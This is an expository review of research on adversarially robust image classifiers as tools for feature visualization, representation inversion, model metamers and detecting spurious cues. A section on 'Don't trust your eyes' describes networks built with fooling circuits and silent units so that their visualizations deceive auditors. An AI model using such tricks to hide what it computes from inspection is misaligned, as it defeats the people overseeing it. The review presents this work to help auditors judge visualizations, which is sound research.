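# Adversarially robust models as tools for feature visualization and model debugging

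## Adversarial training and the difficulty of picturing what a network has learned

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network that still gives the right label when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the picture. Engineers first wanted such networks for security. As a side effect, the internal activity of a robust network is easier to turn into recognizable pictures than that of an ordinary one. Since 2019, several research groups have used those pictures to work out which cues classifiers depend on and which of those cues are bad.

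In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) give an example of a bad cue from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They call a visual attribute a *core feature* of a class if it is always part of the object, and a *spurious feature* if it only tends to appear alongside the object. For the class "band aid", the adhesive strip is core and fingers are spurious. A classifier that depends on fingers can score well on test photographs, which also tend to show fingers, and then fail on a band aid lying on a table. Test accuracy does not reveal this dependence, so finding it requires examining what the network has learned.

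### What a classifier computes, and how to fool it

To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. A deep classifier handles it in two stages. Nearly all of the layers together turn x into a much shorter vector R(x), the *representation*, which in the widely used ResNet-50 architecture has 2,048 coordinates. Each coordinate is a *neural feature*. The *final layer* then computes one score, or logit, for each class c by weighted addition:

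$$\text{logit}_c(x) = w_c \cdot R(x) + b_c$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Only the computation inside R is hard to follow. A person who knew what each coordinate of R(x) responds to could check the rest by arithmetic.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave an early sign that a network's features might not respond to what people expect. The researchers took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give another label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label a range of unrelated photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged about 0.65 per cent of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. Such an altered input is called an *adversarial example*. The direction of the change matters far more than its size.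 When the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, a digit classifier still got about half of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or with no training images in common, so the cause could not be a quirk of one training run.

### Training against the worst case

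Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the expected loss L (a measure of how wrong the answer is) as small as possible over images x and labels y from the data distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick way to produce adversarial examples and put them into the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave *adversarial training* the form that the later work uses. It puts a maximum inside the expectation:

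$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to attack the network by finding the change δ that increases the loss most, and the outer problem is to train the network against that attack. The *perturbation budget* ε caps the size of δ in some norm. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to any single pixel value. Most work on picturing networks uses ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a common budget there is ε = 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If a change of that size is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than 0.008, or about two steps on the usual 256-step scale.

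Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). One training step goes like this, with the settings that Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used on ImageNet:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the network's weights fixed, and move the image a distance of 0.5 in that direction.
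3. If the total change δ now exceeds the budget, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection, and with it the update reads δ ← Π(δ + 0.5·g/‖g‖), where Π does the shrinking.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Make one ordinary update of the weights, using the altered images with their correct labels.

The next time an image comes up, the weights have changed, and the attack starts afresh. (Despite the name, steps 2 and 3 climb the loss. It is descent on its negative.)

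There is decent evidence, though no proof, that PGD finds something close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and got final losses that clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients alone will do much better. Approximations that need less computation can fail badly. When they trained networks against a one-step attack that allowed large perturbations, the networks became resistant to that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

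Adversarial training takes several times as much computation per update because of the seven extra gradients. It also requires a network with more capacity, and the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way assigned every image to the same class. Robust networks also classify unaltered images less accurately than *standard networks*, the ones without adversarial training, and the loss is substantial on the full ImageNet. This loss of accuracy matters most for debugging, because people deploy standard networks for their higher accuracy, so the *inspected network*, the one somebody wants to debug, is usually a standard one.

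### Drawing pictures with the gradient

Researchers have three main ways to visualize a network's internals. *Representation inversion* searches for an image whose representation matches that of a given image x, which gives an idea of what the representation R(x) retains. *Feature visualization* searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen feature. A *saliency map* shows how much each pixel of a given image matters to an output. The simplest kind plots the gradient of that output with respect to the pixels.

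All three depend on the gradient with respect to the pixels, and so does the attack described above. For feature visualization the resemblance is nearly complete. Starting from an image x₀, which may be a photograph or plain noise, one solves

$$\max_\delta \; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

for the chosen coordinate i, by the same kind of repeated gradient step. On a standard network the search succeeds by its own measure, since the activation climbs as high as anyone could want. The picture is another matter. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the usual result as noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns to which the network responds strongly, and they link these patterns to adversarial examples. They admit that the cause is not fully clear. Part of it seems to be the layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, because these leave a checkerboard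 in the gradient. But the main point needs no theory of the cause: if tiny, meaningless-looking changes can push an output anywhere, a search over all possible pixels will find those changes before it finds a dog.

Earlier researchers therefore added something to the search to keep the picture natural, usually one of three things.

The first was a smoothness penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, penalized total variation, roughly the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty favours patches of even colour, but its basic form left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. They removed the spikes by penalizing large differences more heavily, which also made the images somewhat less sharp. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods weaken real edges as well as noise.

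In random transformation, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each gradient step. A pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment stops working when the image moves, so it never builds up.

The strongest constraint is an image generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The search then runs over the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues rate these results as the most photorealistic.

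Recent papers still use the simpler techniques. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing a network's internal features, combines a total-variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which uses feature visualization to check directions that represent concepts, relies on random rotation, scaling and cropping because without them the search produces the same high-frequency artifacts.

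Each of these methods relies on a *prior*, an assumption about what natural images look like, which improves the picture but makes it harder to tell what the network contributed. Suppose a visualization made with a learned generator contains a clear dog's face. The neural feature may respond to dogs' faces, or it may respond to some patch of texture, and the generator, which can only draw plausible things, supplied the rest of the dog. The image alone isn't enough to tell which. Olah and colleagues concede this problem with learned generators, and Engstrom and colleagues extend the complaint to hand-made constraints. Without a prior, the picture faithfully reflects what the network computes, but nobody can read it.

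Engstrom and colleagues proposed imposing the prior during training instead of during visualization. If people do not notice the changes within the budget, adversarial training pushes the network to ignore them too. The researchers compare this with convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the frame. After adversarial training, they could run the plain search above without a penalty, jitter or generator and get recognizable pictures.

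Adversarial training improves feature visualization by changing the network. The choice of norm and perturbation budget still imposes a prior, but that prior now acts through the weights, so a picture of a robust network can be both readable and faithful to that network. Someone who visualizes a robust network to debug a standard classifier needs a further argument that the two have the same faults, because the robust network has different weights and lower accuracy.

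### Patterns that people cannot see

One influential hypothesis implies that the relative must differ in an important respect. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that standard networks are sensitive to tiny changes because tiny patterns really do predict the label. Take a problem with two classes, y = +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

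$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards usefulness only, so a standard network picks up both kinds. (These features are more general than the coordinates of R(x), and a single neural feature may mix several.)

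"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers gave each training image a random new label, then altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that label. To a person, the resulting images just look mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog with the label "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it scored 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent after normal training. In a harder test, they relabelled every image in a class as the same other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7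 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on ImageNet. The invisible alterations must have carried information that also holds for real images.

If a standard network depends on patterns that mean nothing to people, then a picture of it that people find meaningful leaves out some of those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues draw this conclusion, and say that explanations both readable and faithful will require training networks differently.

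Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can also have causes outside the hypothesis, and cite some that carry no useful information about the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in masked parts of an image, and found that they mostly don't. On CIFAR-10, in the least favourable of four training methods, images with only robust features gave 79 per cent of the accuracy of the original images, and images with only non-robust features gave 31 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. This is a good objection to calling them real properties of the objects, but it does little to reassure anyone debugging a classifier trained on labels, because the shortcuts work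 in that kind of training.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once to shift one that matters to the output. They found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small artificial networks. For a real ResNet-18, they had only an indirect measure, which also suggested a reduction. Less overlap would explain why single neurons in robust networks are easier to interpret, and having fewer features might explain these networks' lower accuracy.

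The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong input features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The network could hardly have kept them, because "non-robust" here meant only weak, and the attack's budget was several times larger than any of the weak features. On either account, adversarial training changes which features a network has, and does not just make the old ones easier to see.

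For debugging, it matters that a spurious feature can also be robust. Fingers beside a band aid are a spurious cue, but they are robust because no change within the perturbation budget can remove a finger. Adversarial training therefore doesn't discourage a network from using them, so a robust network may well learn the same bad cue as a standard one, and its pictures can then show it. Those pictures will not show an invisible pattern that only the standard network depends on.

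## Recovering images from a robust network's representation

A ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels to a representation of 2,048. To find out by inversion what survives, Engstrom and colleagues used two photographs, a source x₁ and a target x₂, and searched for the change to the source that brings its representation as close as possible to the target's:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

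They reasoned that if the representation encodes what is in a picture, two pictures with the same representation should show the same things. The search could then succeed only by making the source look like the target.

On a standard network, the altered image ends up with almost the same representation as the target but still looks almost exactly like the source. It is in effect an adversarial example optimized to match all 2,048 coordinates of the target's representation instead of a label.

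On a robust ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 3, the same search gives an image that people would take for a version of the target. The image has the target's main features but is not an exact copy, and this held for different source images. The search took 10,000 gradient steps. Its limit of 1,000 on the size of δ had no effect, since even an all-black and an all-white image are only about 388 apart.

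Most of these experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "turtle" and "insect". The task is easy, and robustness lowers accuracy only a little. The robust network classified 92.4 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and the standard one 98.0 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the inversions on the full ImageNet, where the figures were 57.9 and 76.1 per cent, and got nearly identical results, so the recovered images don't depend on using the easier dataset.

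### How far the image has to move

There is a dull explanation for all this. Adversarial training makes a network stable within a distance of 3 from its training images, and perhaps the search merely has to step outside that small zone before it can cheat as usual. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues capped the size of δ at a radius r and measured how close the search could get, relative to the size of the target's representation:

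$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} \frac{\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

A distance of zero is a perfect match. For the standard network, the distance fell close to zero when the image had hardly changed. For the robust network, the distance stayed high until r was far larger than 3, so the effect of training extends well beyond the size of the changes used to attack the network. Even under a tight cap on changes to the image, where the match was poor, some salient features of the target appeared in it.

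Engstrom and colleagues took this as a sign that, for robust networks, images may have to be similar in content to have similar representations. But the curve shows only that the image must change a lot, not necessarily towards the target.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, went looking for large changes of the wrong kind. They added a term to the search that rewards the image for looking unlike the target, using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that other researchers had tuned to human judgements:

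$$\min_x \; \frac{\|R(x_2)-R(x)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2} - \lambda\,\text{LPIPS}(x, x_2)$$

With this term, even a robust ResNet-50 yielded images that matched the target's representation but looked nothing like the target. In this worst case, every network tested had almost no agreement with human perception. So the strong claim is false, leaving only a weaker claim about what a search without this term tends to find.

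That weaker claim has good support. Nanda and colleagues also ran the plain search and asked paid online workers whether each result looked more like the target or the noise the search started from. For ImageNet ResNet-50s, the workers chose the target 99.5 per cent of the time with the robust network and 5.3 per cent with the standard one. This is an easy test, since a result only has to look more like a photograph than like static. The robust network also did well in a harder test, in which workers matched each inversion to one of three photographs chosen to resemble one another. They were right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

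Adversarial training did not produce this result with every architecture. On CIFAR-10, robust versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 scored 96 per cent or more in the two-way choice, but a robust VGG-16 scored only 39 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks, because the hostile search makes them all look equally bad. That is reasonable for a ranking, but someone debugging a single network should remember that an inversion is one sample from a large set of images with the same representation, and that the plain search picks one favorable to the network.

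### Unfamiliar images and points in between

Engstrom and colleagues also inverted images unlike anything in the training data. Their targets were structured random patterns and pictures from ImageNet classes outside the nine that the network had learned. They started from random noise so that nothing in the result could be left over from a source photograph. The results still resembled the targets. The representation therefore held enough information to approximate the appearance of other objects, even though telling the nine animal classes apart did not require it.

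Inversion also makes it possible to blend two images by content. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, one looks for the image whose representation lies on the straight line between the two:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \|\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda)R(x_2) - R(x)\|_2$$

With a robust network, a series of such images changes plausibly from one photograph into the other. Mixing the pixels directly gives a double exposure, with both objects faintly visible. With a standard network, the result looks much like that double exposure, because the search started from it and barely had to change it.

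Because the classifier's final layer is linear, each logit changes at a constant rate along the straight line, from its value at one end to its value at the other. A good series of blended images therefore shows how a picture can change as the score for a class rises at a constant rate. Image generators can also produce smooth blends, but only between images they can generate.

### Decoders that learn the inversion

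Ten thousand gradient steps per picture is slow. The alternative is to train a second network, a *decoder*, that turns activations back into an image in a single pass. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, did this for robust and standard classifiers, with a decoder G that has the classifier's own layers in reverse order. If f = F(x) stands for the activations of the chosen layer, the decoder learns from up to three losses:

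- The pixel loss, ‖x − G(f)‖₁, penalizes differences from the original image.
- The feature loss, ‖f − F(G(f))‖₂², penalizes a reconstruction whose own activations differ from f.
- The adversarial loss, −log D(G(f)), uses another network D that learns to tell real photographs from reconstructions. The decoder's loss falls as D becomes more likely to take its output for a photograph. (The name is unfortunate. This loss has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

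They scored the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels. A gain of 2 decibels means about 37 per cent less squared error.

| Classifier | Losses for the decoder | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pixel | 17.6 dB | 19.9 dB |
| AlexNet | Pixel, feature | 14.5 dB | 17.2 dB |
| AlexNet | Pixel, feature, adversarial | 15.1 dB | 17.2 dB |
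| VGG-16 | Pixel, feature | 18.4 dB | 21.1 dB |

The robust networks did better in every row, even though the robust VGG-16 was much less accurate as a classifier than the standard one (48.7 per cent against 65.0). The one exception was on another measure: with all three losses, the standard AlexNet scored slightly better on LPIPS. A likely reason is that the adversarial loss trains the decoder to produce natural-looking detail whether or not the activations contain it.

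The decoder for robust features was trained only on low-resolution images, but it also reconstructed high-resolution photographs accurately and handled enlarged images. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues report that it was more accurate than the step-by-step search of Engstrom and colleagues.

However, a more accurate reconstruction is not necessarily more faithful, because a trained decoder adds a prior, just as an image generator does. The comparison between robust and standard networks is fairer because both got the same kind of decoder, but it concerns an earlier layer than the representation. AlexNet's layer has 9,216 activations that keep some of the image's spatial layout, so these scores are weak evidence of what reaches the final layer of a ResNet-50.

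A decoder can recover a rough version of the photograph from a standard AlexNet's representation, so the representation retains much of the information. Missing information is therefore not the main reason the plain search fails on standard networks.

### Model metamers

In colour vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They tested whether people could still name what was shown in *model metamers*, images that produce the same activations in a network as some natural image.

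They took 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as "bear", "chair" and "truck". For each photograph and each of several layers, they started from noise and ran 24,000 gradient steps to match the activations at that layer. They kept the resulting metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and the match was better than any expected by chance, judged on three measures against a million random pairs of training images. Since every layer receives only the output of earlier ones, a match at one layer carries through to all later layers and to the prediction.

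Participants then saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct about 6 per cent of the time.

People could recognize metamers from the early layers of all ten standard networks in the main comparison, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the last layers. Last-layer metamers were no easier to recognize when the networks had been trained without labels, or on images with textures altered to make the networks rely more on shape.

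Adversarial training helped in both architectures that Feather and colleagues tried it on, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, so the benefit comes from using worst-case changes rather than from exposure to noise. They also tried an older remedy, Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty, when generating metamers from a standard AlexNet. It made the metamers easier to recognize, but not by as much as adversarial training did.

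The robust networks still failed the test, because people recognized their late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs in every case. The task was also lenient, since even a badly distorted picture can be enough to choose among 16 icons. This result is consistent with the 99.5 per cent that Nanda and colleagues report, because an image can be closer to a photograph than to static without being clear enough to name.

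More robust networks apparently give pictures that are only slightly clearer, if at all. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognizability of final-layer metamers was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified AlexNets. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in image size, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognized the first network's metamers much more often.

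A network is robust if it gives the same label to images that people cannot tell apart. It has readable metamers if images that produce the same activations look to people like the same kind of thing. Neither property implies the other, and adversarial training directly enforces only robustness.

Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The others mostly misclassified late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 and did better on those from robust networks. Across networks and layers, the metamers that other networks classified correctly were largely the ones people recognized. This suggests that much of what makes a standard network's metamers unrecognizable is peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. This is a mixed result for debugging a standard network, because those peculiarities are part of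 how it behaves.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a way to cancel out the peculiarities of individual networks without retraining them. The search switches between several networks every few steps, so the image has to suit all of them. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognizable, but the combined search could produce natural-looking ones. Such an image shows what the networks have in common, so it is poorly suited to finding a fault in one of them.

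### Robust vision-language encoders

Inversion also works on newer and larger networks. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that map a picture and its caption to nearby points in a shared space. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made its image encoder φ robust by further training on attacked images. One of their two methods needs no labels. It keeps the output for an attacked image close to what the original encoder gives for the clean one, by minimizing

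$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

They then started from a grey image with slight noise and ran 500 gradient steps to match a photograph's output vector, which in their main model has only 640 numbers. The original CLIP produced noise, while the robust version recovered the subject, colours and layout, and even small pieces of text in the picture. A cap of 100 on the ℓ2 size of the change acted as a mild prior on the search. The architecture also affected the results, since images from a robust version of DINO, an encoder that cuts its input into patches, often showed a pattern of squares.

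Croce and colleagues also tested whether an inversion made with one encoder resembles the original photograph according to other encoders. They inverted 100 photographs and used each encoder to score the similarity between the result and the photograph, with 1 as the maximum. Inversions of the original CLIP scored 0.99 with CLIP itself and 0.07 with DINO. Inversions of the robust CLIP scored 0.43 with DINO and 0.70 with the original CLIP. So an image recovered from this robust encoder also reflects the original CLIP's representation to some extent, perhaps because the robust encoder was trained to keep its outputs close to the original's. These scores don't show how far the same holds for classifiers trained without that constraint.

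The shared space also allows a search for an image whose vector matches a caption's. When Croce and colleagues ran this search with robust encoders, it produced recognizable subjects, including famous paintings and public figures. The original CLIP could do something similar only when the search averaged over many shifted and recoloured copies of the image, which the encoder does not do in normal use.

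*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that making CLIP's text encoder robust also improves reconstruction of a sentence from its vector. The reconstructions mostly recover the sentence's words and not their order, which fits earlier evidence that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered bag of words.

### Information kept and information used

Suppose someone inverts a robust network's representation of a band aid on a hand, and the fingers appear in the reconstruction. This shows that the representation retained the fingers, but not that the classifier relies on them to predict "band aid".

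Feather and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that simply copies its input. It would pass the metamer test perfectly, because only the original image could match its activations, but it would do nothing to classify the image. The nine-class network of Engstrom and colleagues is a real example, since images of objects outside its classes could be reconstructed from its representation.

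A representation can contain information that the final layer doesn't use. If W is the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors w_c, adding a vector v to the representation changes the logits by Wv, so the logits stay the same when Wv = 0. With 2,048 coordinates and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions have this property, and with nine classes, at least 2,039 do. An attribute stored along such a direction could appear clearly in an inversion and have no effect on the prediction. Real attributes will seldom lie exactly along these directions, but an attribute with a very small effect on the logits would look just as prominent in the image.

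A feature missing from an inversion may still matter to the classifier. For example, a standard network may well depend on a dog's face in ordinary photographs, yet its metamer of the dog may look like static, because the search has replaced the face with patterns that set off the same activations. Nanda and colleagues showed that such substitutes exist for robust networks too.

We can safely infer what an encoder discards only when two images with the same representation differ in one known respect. Croce and colleagues came close to this when they inverted the same vector from several random starts. The resulting images differed mainly by small shifts and left-right mirroring, so the encoder probably retains little information about which way an object faces, and a classifier built on its output could hardly use that information.

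To find out whether a classifier uses the fingers, one has to know which coordinates of the representation respond to fingers and what weight the final layer gives them for "band aid". Reconstructing the whole image by inversion cannot isolate these coordinates, because it matches all 2,048 together.

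## Picturing single features by direct optimization

Feature visualization can isolate a single coordinate, R(x)_i, because it maximizes only one at a time. A person then looks at the resulting image to work out what that coordinate responds to.

### Climbing the gradient of one coordinate

Engstrom and colleagues ran the plain search as follows:

1. Pick a coordinate i of the representation.
2. Pick a starting image x₀, which can be random noise, plain grey or a photograph.
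3. Compute the gradient g of R(x)_i with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed.
4. Move the image a distance of 1 in that direction, x ← x + g/‖g‖.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 two hundred times in all.

With a standard ResNet-50, the image often still looks like its starting point after these steps, and any visible changes tend to be abstract patterns. With a robust ResNet-50, the same steps produce things people can recognize.

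Engstrom and colleagues ran the search for each coordinate from several starting images, and the same concept appeared whether they began with noise or a photograph. This consistency makes the resulting pictures better evidence of what each coordinate represents.

For two coordinates chosen at random, they also compared a picture optimized from plain grey with the three test images that activated the coordinate most and the three that activated it least. The concept in the picture also appeared in the top images. This check is more useful for debugging because the search did not use those photographs. The match therefore suggests that the coordinate responds to the same concept in ordinary use.

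The evidence is limited, though. The researchers judged the matches by eye, mostly on the network with nine broad animal classes. They published many more pictures of randomly chosen coordinates, and similar ones for the full ImageNet, but they did not count how many of the 2,048 coordinates a person could name.

Standard networks give better images when the search is regularized. Olah and colleagues had used the regularized methods described earlier to picture the same layer of GoogLeNet, a standard classifier from 2014 also known as Inception-V1. The images were attractive, but Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons there "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". Engstrom and colleagues reproduced those images and added their own for a standard VGG-16, using random shifts and rotations. They chose VGG-16 because it gave the best results of the modern standard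 architectures. They judged the VGG-16 images much better than those from the plain search on a standard network, but still much harder to make out than those from the robust ResNet-50.

The networks in that comparison differ in architecture as well as robustness, and the robust network in the main comparison had learned nine classes instead of a thousand. The people who proposed the method also judged its results. A fairer test would apply one procedure to a robust and a standard ResNet-50 and ask outsiders what they can learn from the pictures. Other researchers later ran this test, described below.

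### How far the picture travels

Engstrom and colleagues do not compare the distances in their visualizations with the training budget of 3. A change of size d, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, alters each value by d/√150,528, or about d/388.

| ℓ2 size of the change | Change per value, on a scale from 0 to 1 | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | The usual training budget |
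| 30 | 0.08 | Ten times that budget |
| 200 | 0.52 | The furthest that 200 steps of length 1 can go |
| 388 | 1 | All black to all white |
| 500 | Impossible | A cap this high rules nothing out |

As in the inversions, the nominal cap of 1,000 had no effect, so only the number of steps limited the search. Two hundred steps can move the image at most 200 from its starting point, and will move it less than that because the path bends. But no image is more than 194 from plain mid-grey, so a search that starts there could in principle reach any image.

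A grey starting image also lies far outside the region where training enforced robustness. That region extends only a distance of 3 from each training photograph, while even a photograph whose values each differ from mid-grey by just 0.1 is 39 away from the grey image.

The training objective therefore does not guarantee a readable picture. Experiments show that readable pictures appear anyway, which agrees with the inversion experiments, where training also had effects well beyond the budget. However, a particular coordinate could still produce an unreadable picture without any warning. It is also unclear whether a coordinate behaves the same way on these remote images as it does on photographs.

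### Adding a feature to a photograph

One way to stay nearer to real images is to start from a photograph and stop early. Engstrom and colleagues call this *feature manipulation*. Because the chosen feature enters the picture gradually, they could halt the search while the original content was still visible. Their rule was to stop as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded every other coordinate of the representation:

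$$R(x)_i > \max_{j\neq i} R(x)_j$$

Optimizing one coordinate spread stripes over the animal in the photograph, and optimizing another gave the animal red limbs. The researchers chose the labels "stripes" and "red limbs" by interpreting the results. They also published examples with randomly chosen coordinates and photographs.

They describe the stopping rule as a heuristic, and it is partly arbitrary. Doubling coordinate i and halving all the final layer's weights on it would leave every prediction the same but make the search stop sooner. The amount of "stripes" in the final image is therefore a poor measure of how much stripes matter to the classifier.

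Feature manipulation is more informative than an image optimized from noise for studying a particular photograph. If the optimization darkens and multiplies the bars of a cage behind a bird, the feature probably responds to the bars and not the bird. Later debugging methods use the technique for this purpose, where it is called *feature attack*.

### Networks built to give false pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined how reliable feature visualizations are. They call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently on the images that matter, and they built such units to show that this can happen.

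Their *fooling circuit* combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small detector. The detector's output z is 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a visualization in progress. With a constant k larger than any activation of D or F, the new unit computes

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kz) + \max(0,\, F + kz - k)$$

A equals F for a photograph (z = 1) and D for a visualization (z = 0), because the other term vanishes in each case. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a donut.

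Visualizations are easy to detect because they start as noise and never come to look much like photographs. The detector was right 99.5 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet such a circuit and could then swap the units' visualizations at will. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small modification, they could also make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*.

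Another trick needs no detector and relies on the fact that a visualization usually drives a unit's activation far higher than any photograph does. The researchers added extra units to one layer of a standard ResNet-50, with a threshold so high that photographs never activate them. Once the search pushes the activation past that threshold, these *silent units* turn on and determine the picture. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change.

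Geirhos and colleagues also tried both tricks on a robust network, a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255. The fooling circuit requires only a detector that can tell visualizations from photographs, and the one they had trained on GoogLeNet's visualizations did this for the robust network with 99.2 per cent accuracy. They had to adjust the silent units because visualizations and photographs produced more similar activations in the robust network. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualization did. The researchers therefore lowered the threshold so that activations for 99 per cent of test images stayed below it. The visualizations again became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy fell from 63.9 to 63.8 per cent.

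So robustness does not protect against someone who has altered the network to deceive. This matters to an outside auditor, such as a regulator who receives a network from a company with something to hide. A person debugging a network they trained themselves has little reason to suspect a planted circuit. For them, the overlap in activations is mildly encouraging, because some of a robust network's visualizations produce activations within the range that photographs do. Stopping the search early, as in feature manipulation, might also avoid the silent units, which do nothing until the activation exceeds most of that range.

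### Whether visualizations and photographs take the same path

The fooling circuit sends visualizations and photographs along different paths through the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in unmodified networks. They used the last layer of an ordinary GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class, and made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations from a visualization and those from photographs of the same class. They rescaled the correlations so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0.

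The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization of "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes are. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Unfamiliar subject matter is not enough to explain the gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from a collection that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Two of these photographs showing the same kind of object still produced much more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

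Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, and they recommend using it to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. The advice is sound, but the result concerns one standard network. They did not run the comparison on a robust network, so it is still unknown whether robust visualizations would pass the same test, though finding out would take little work. The comparison would need changes for the representation, because its coordinates have no known correct class. A picture of stripes alone should also produce different activations from a photograph of a striped animal on a sofa, since the sofa activates units too.

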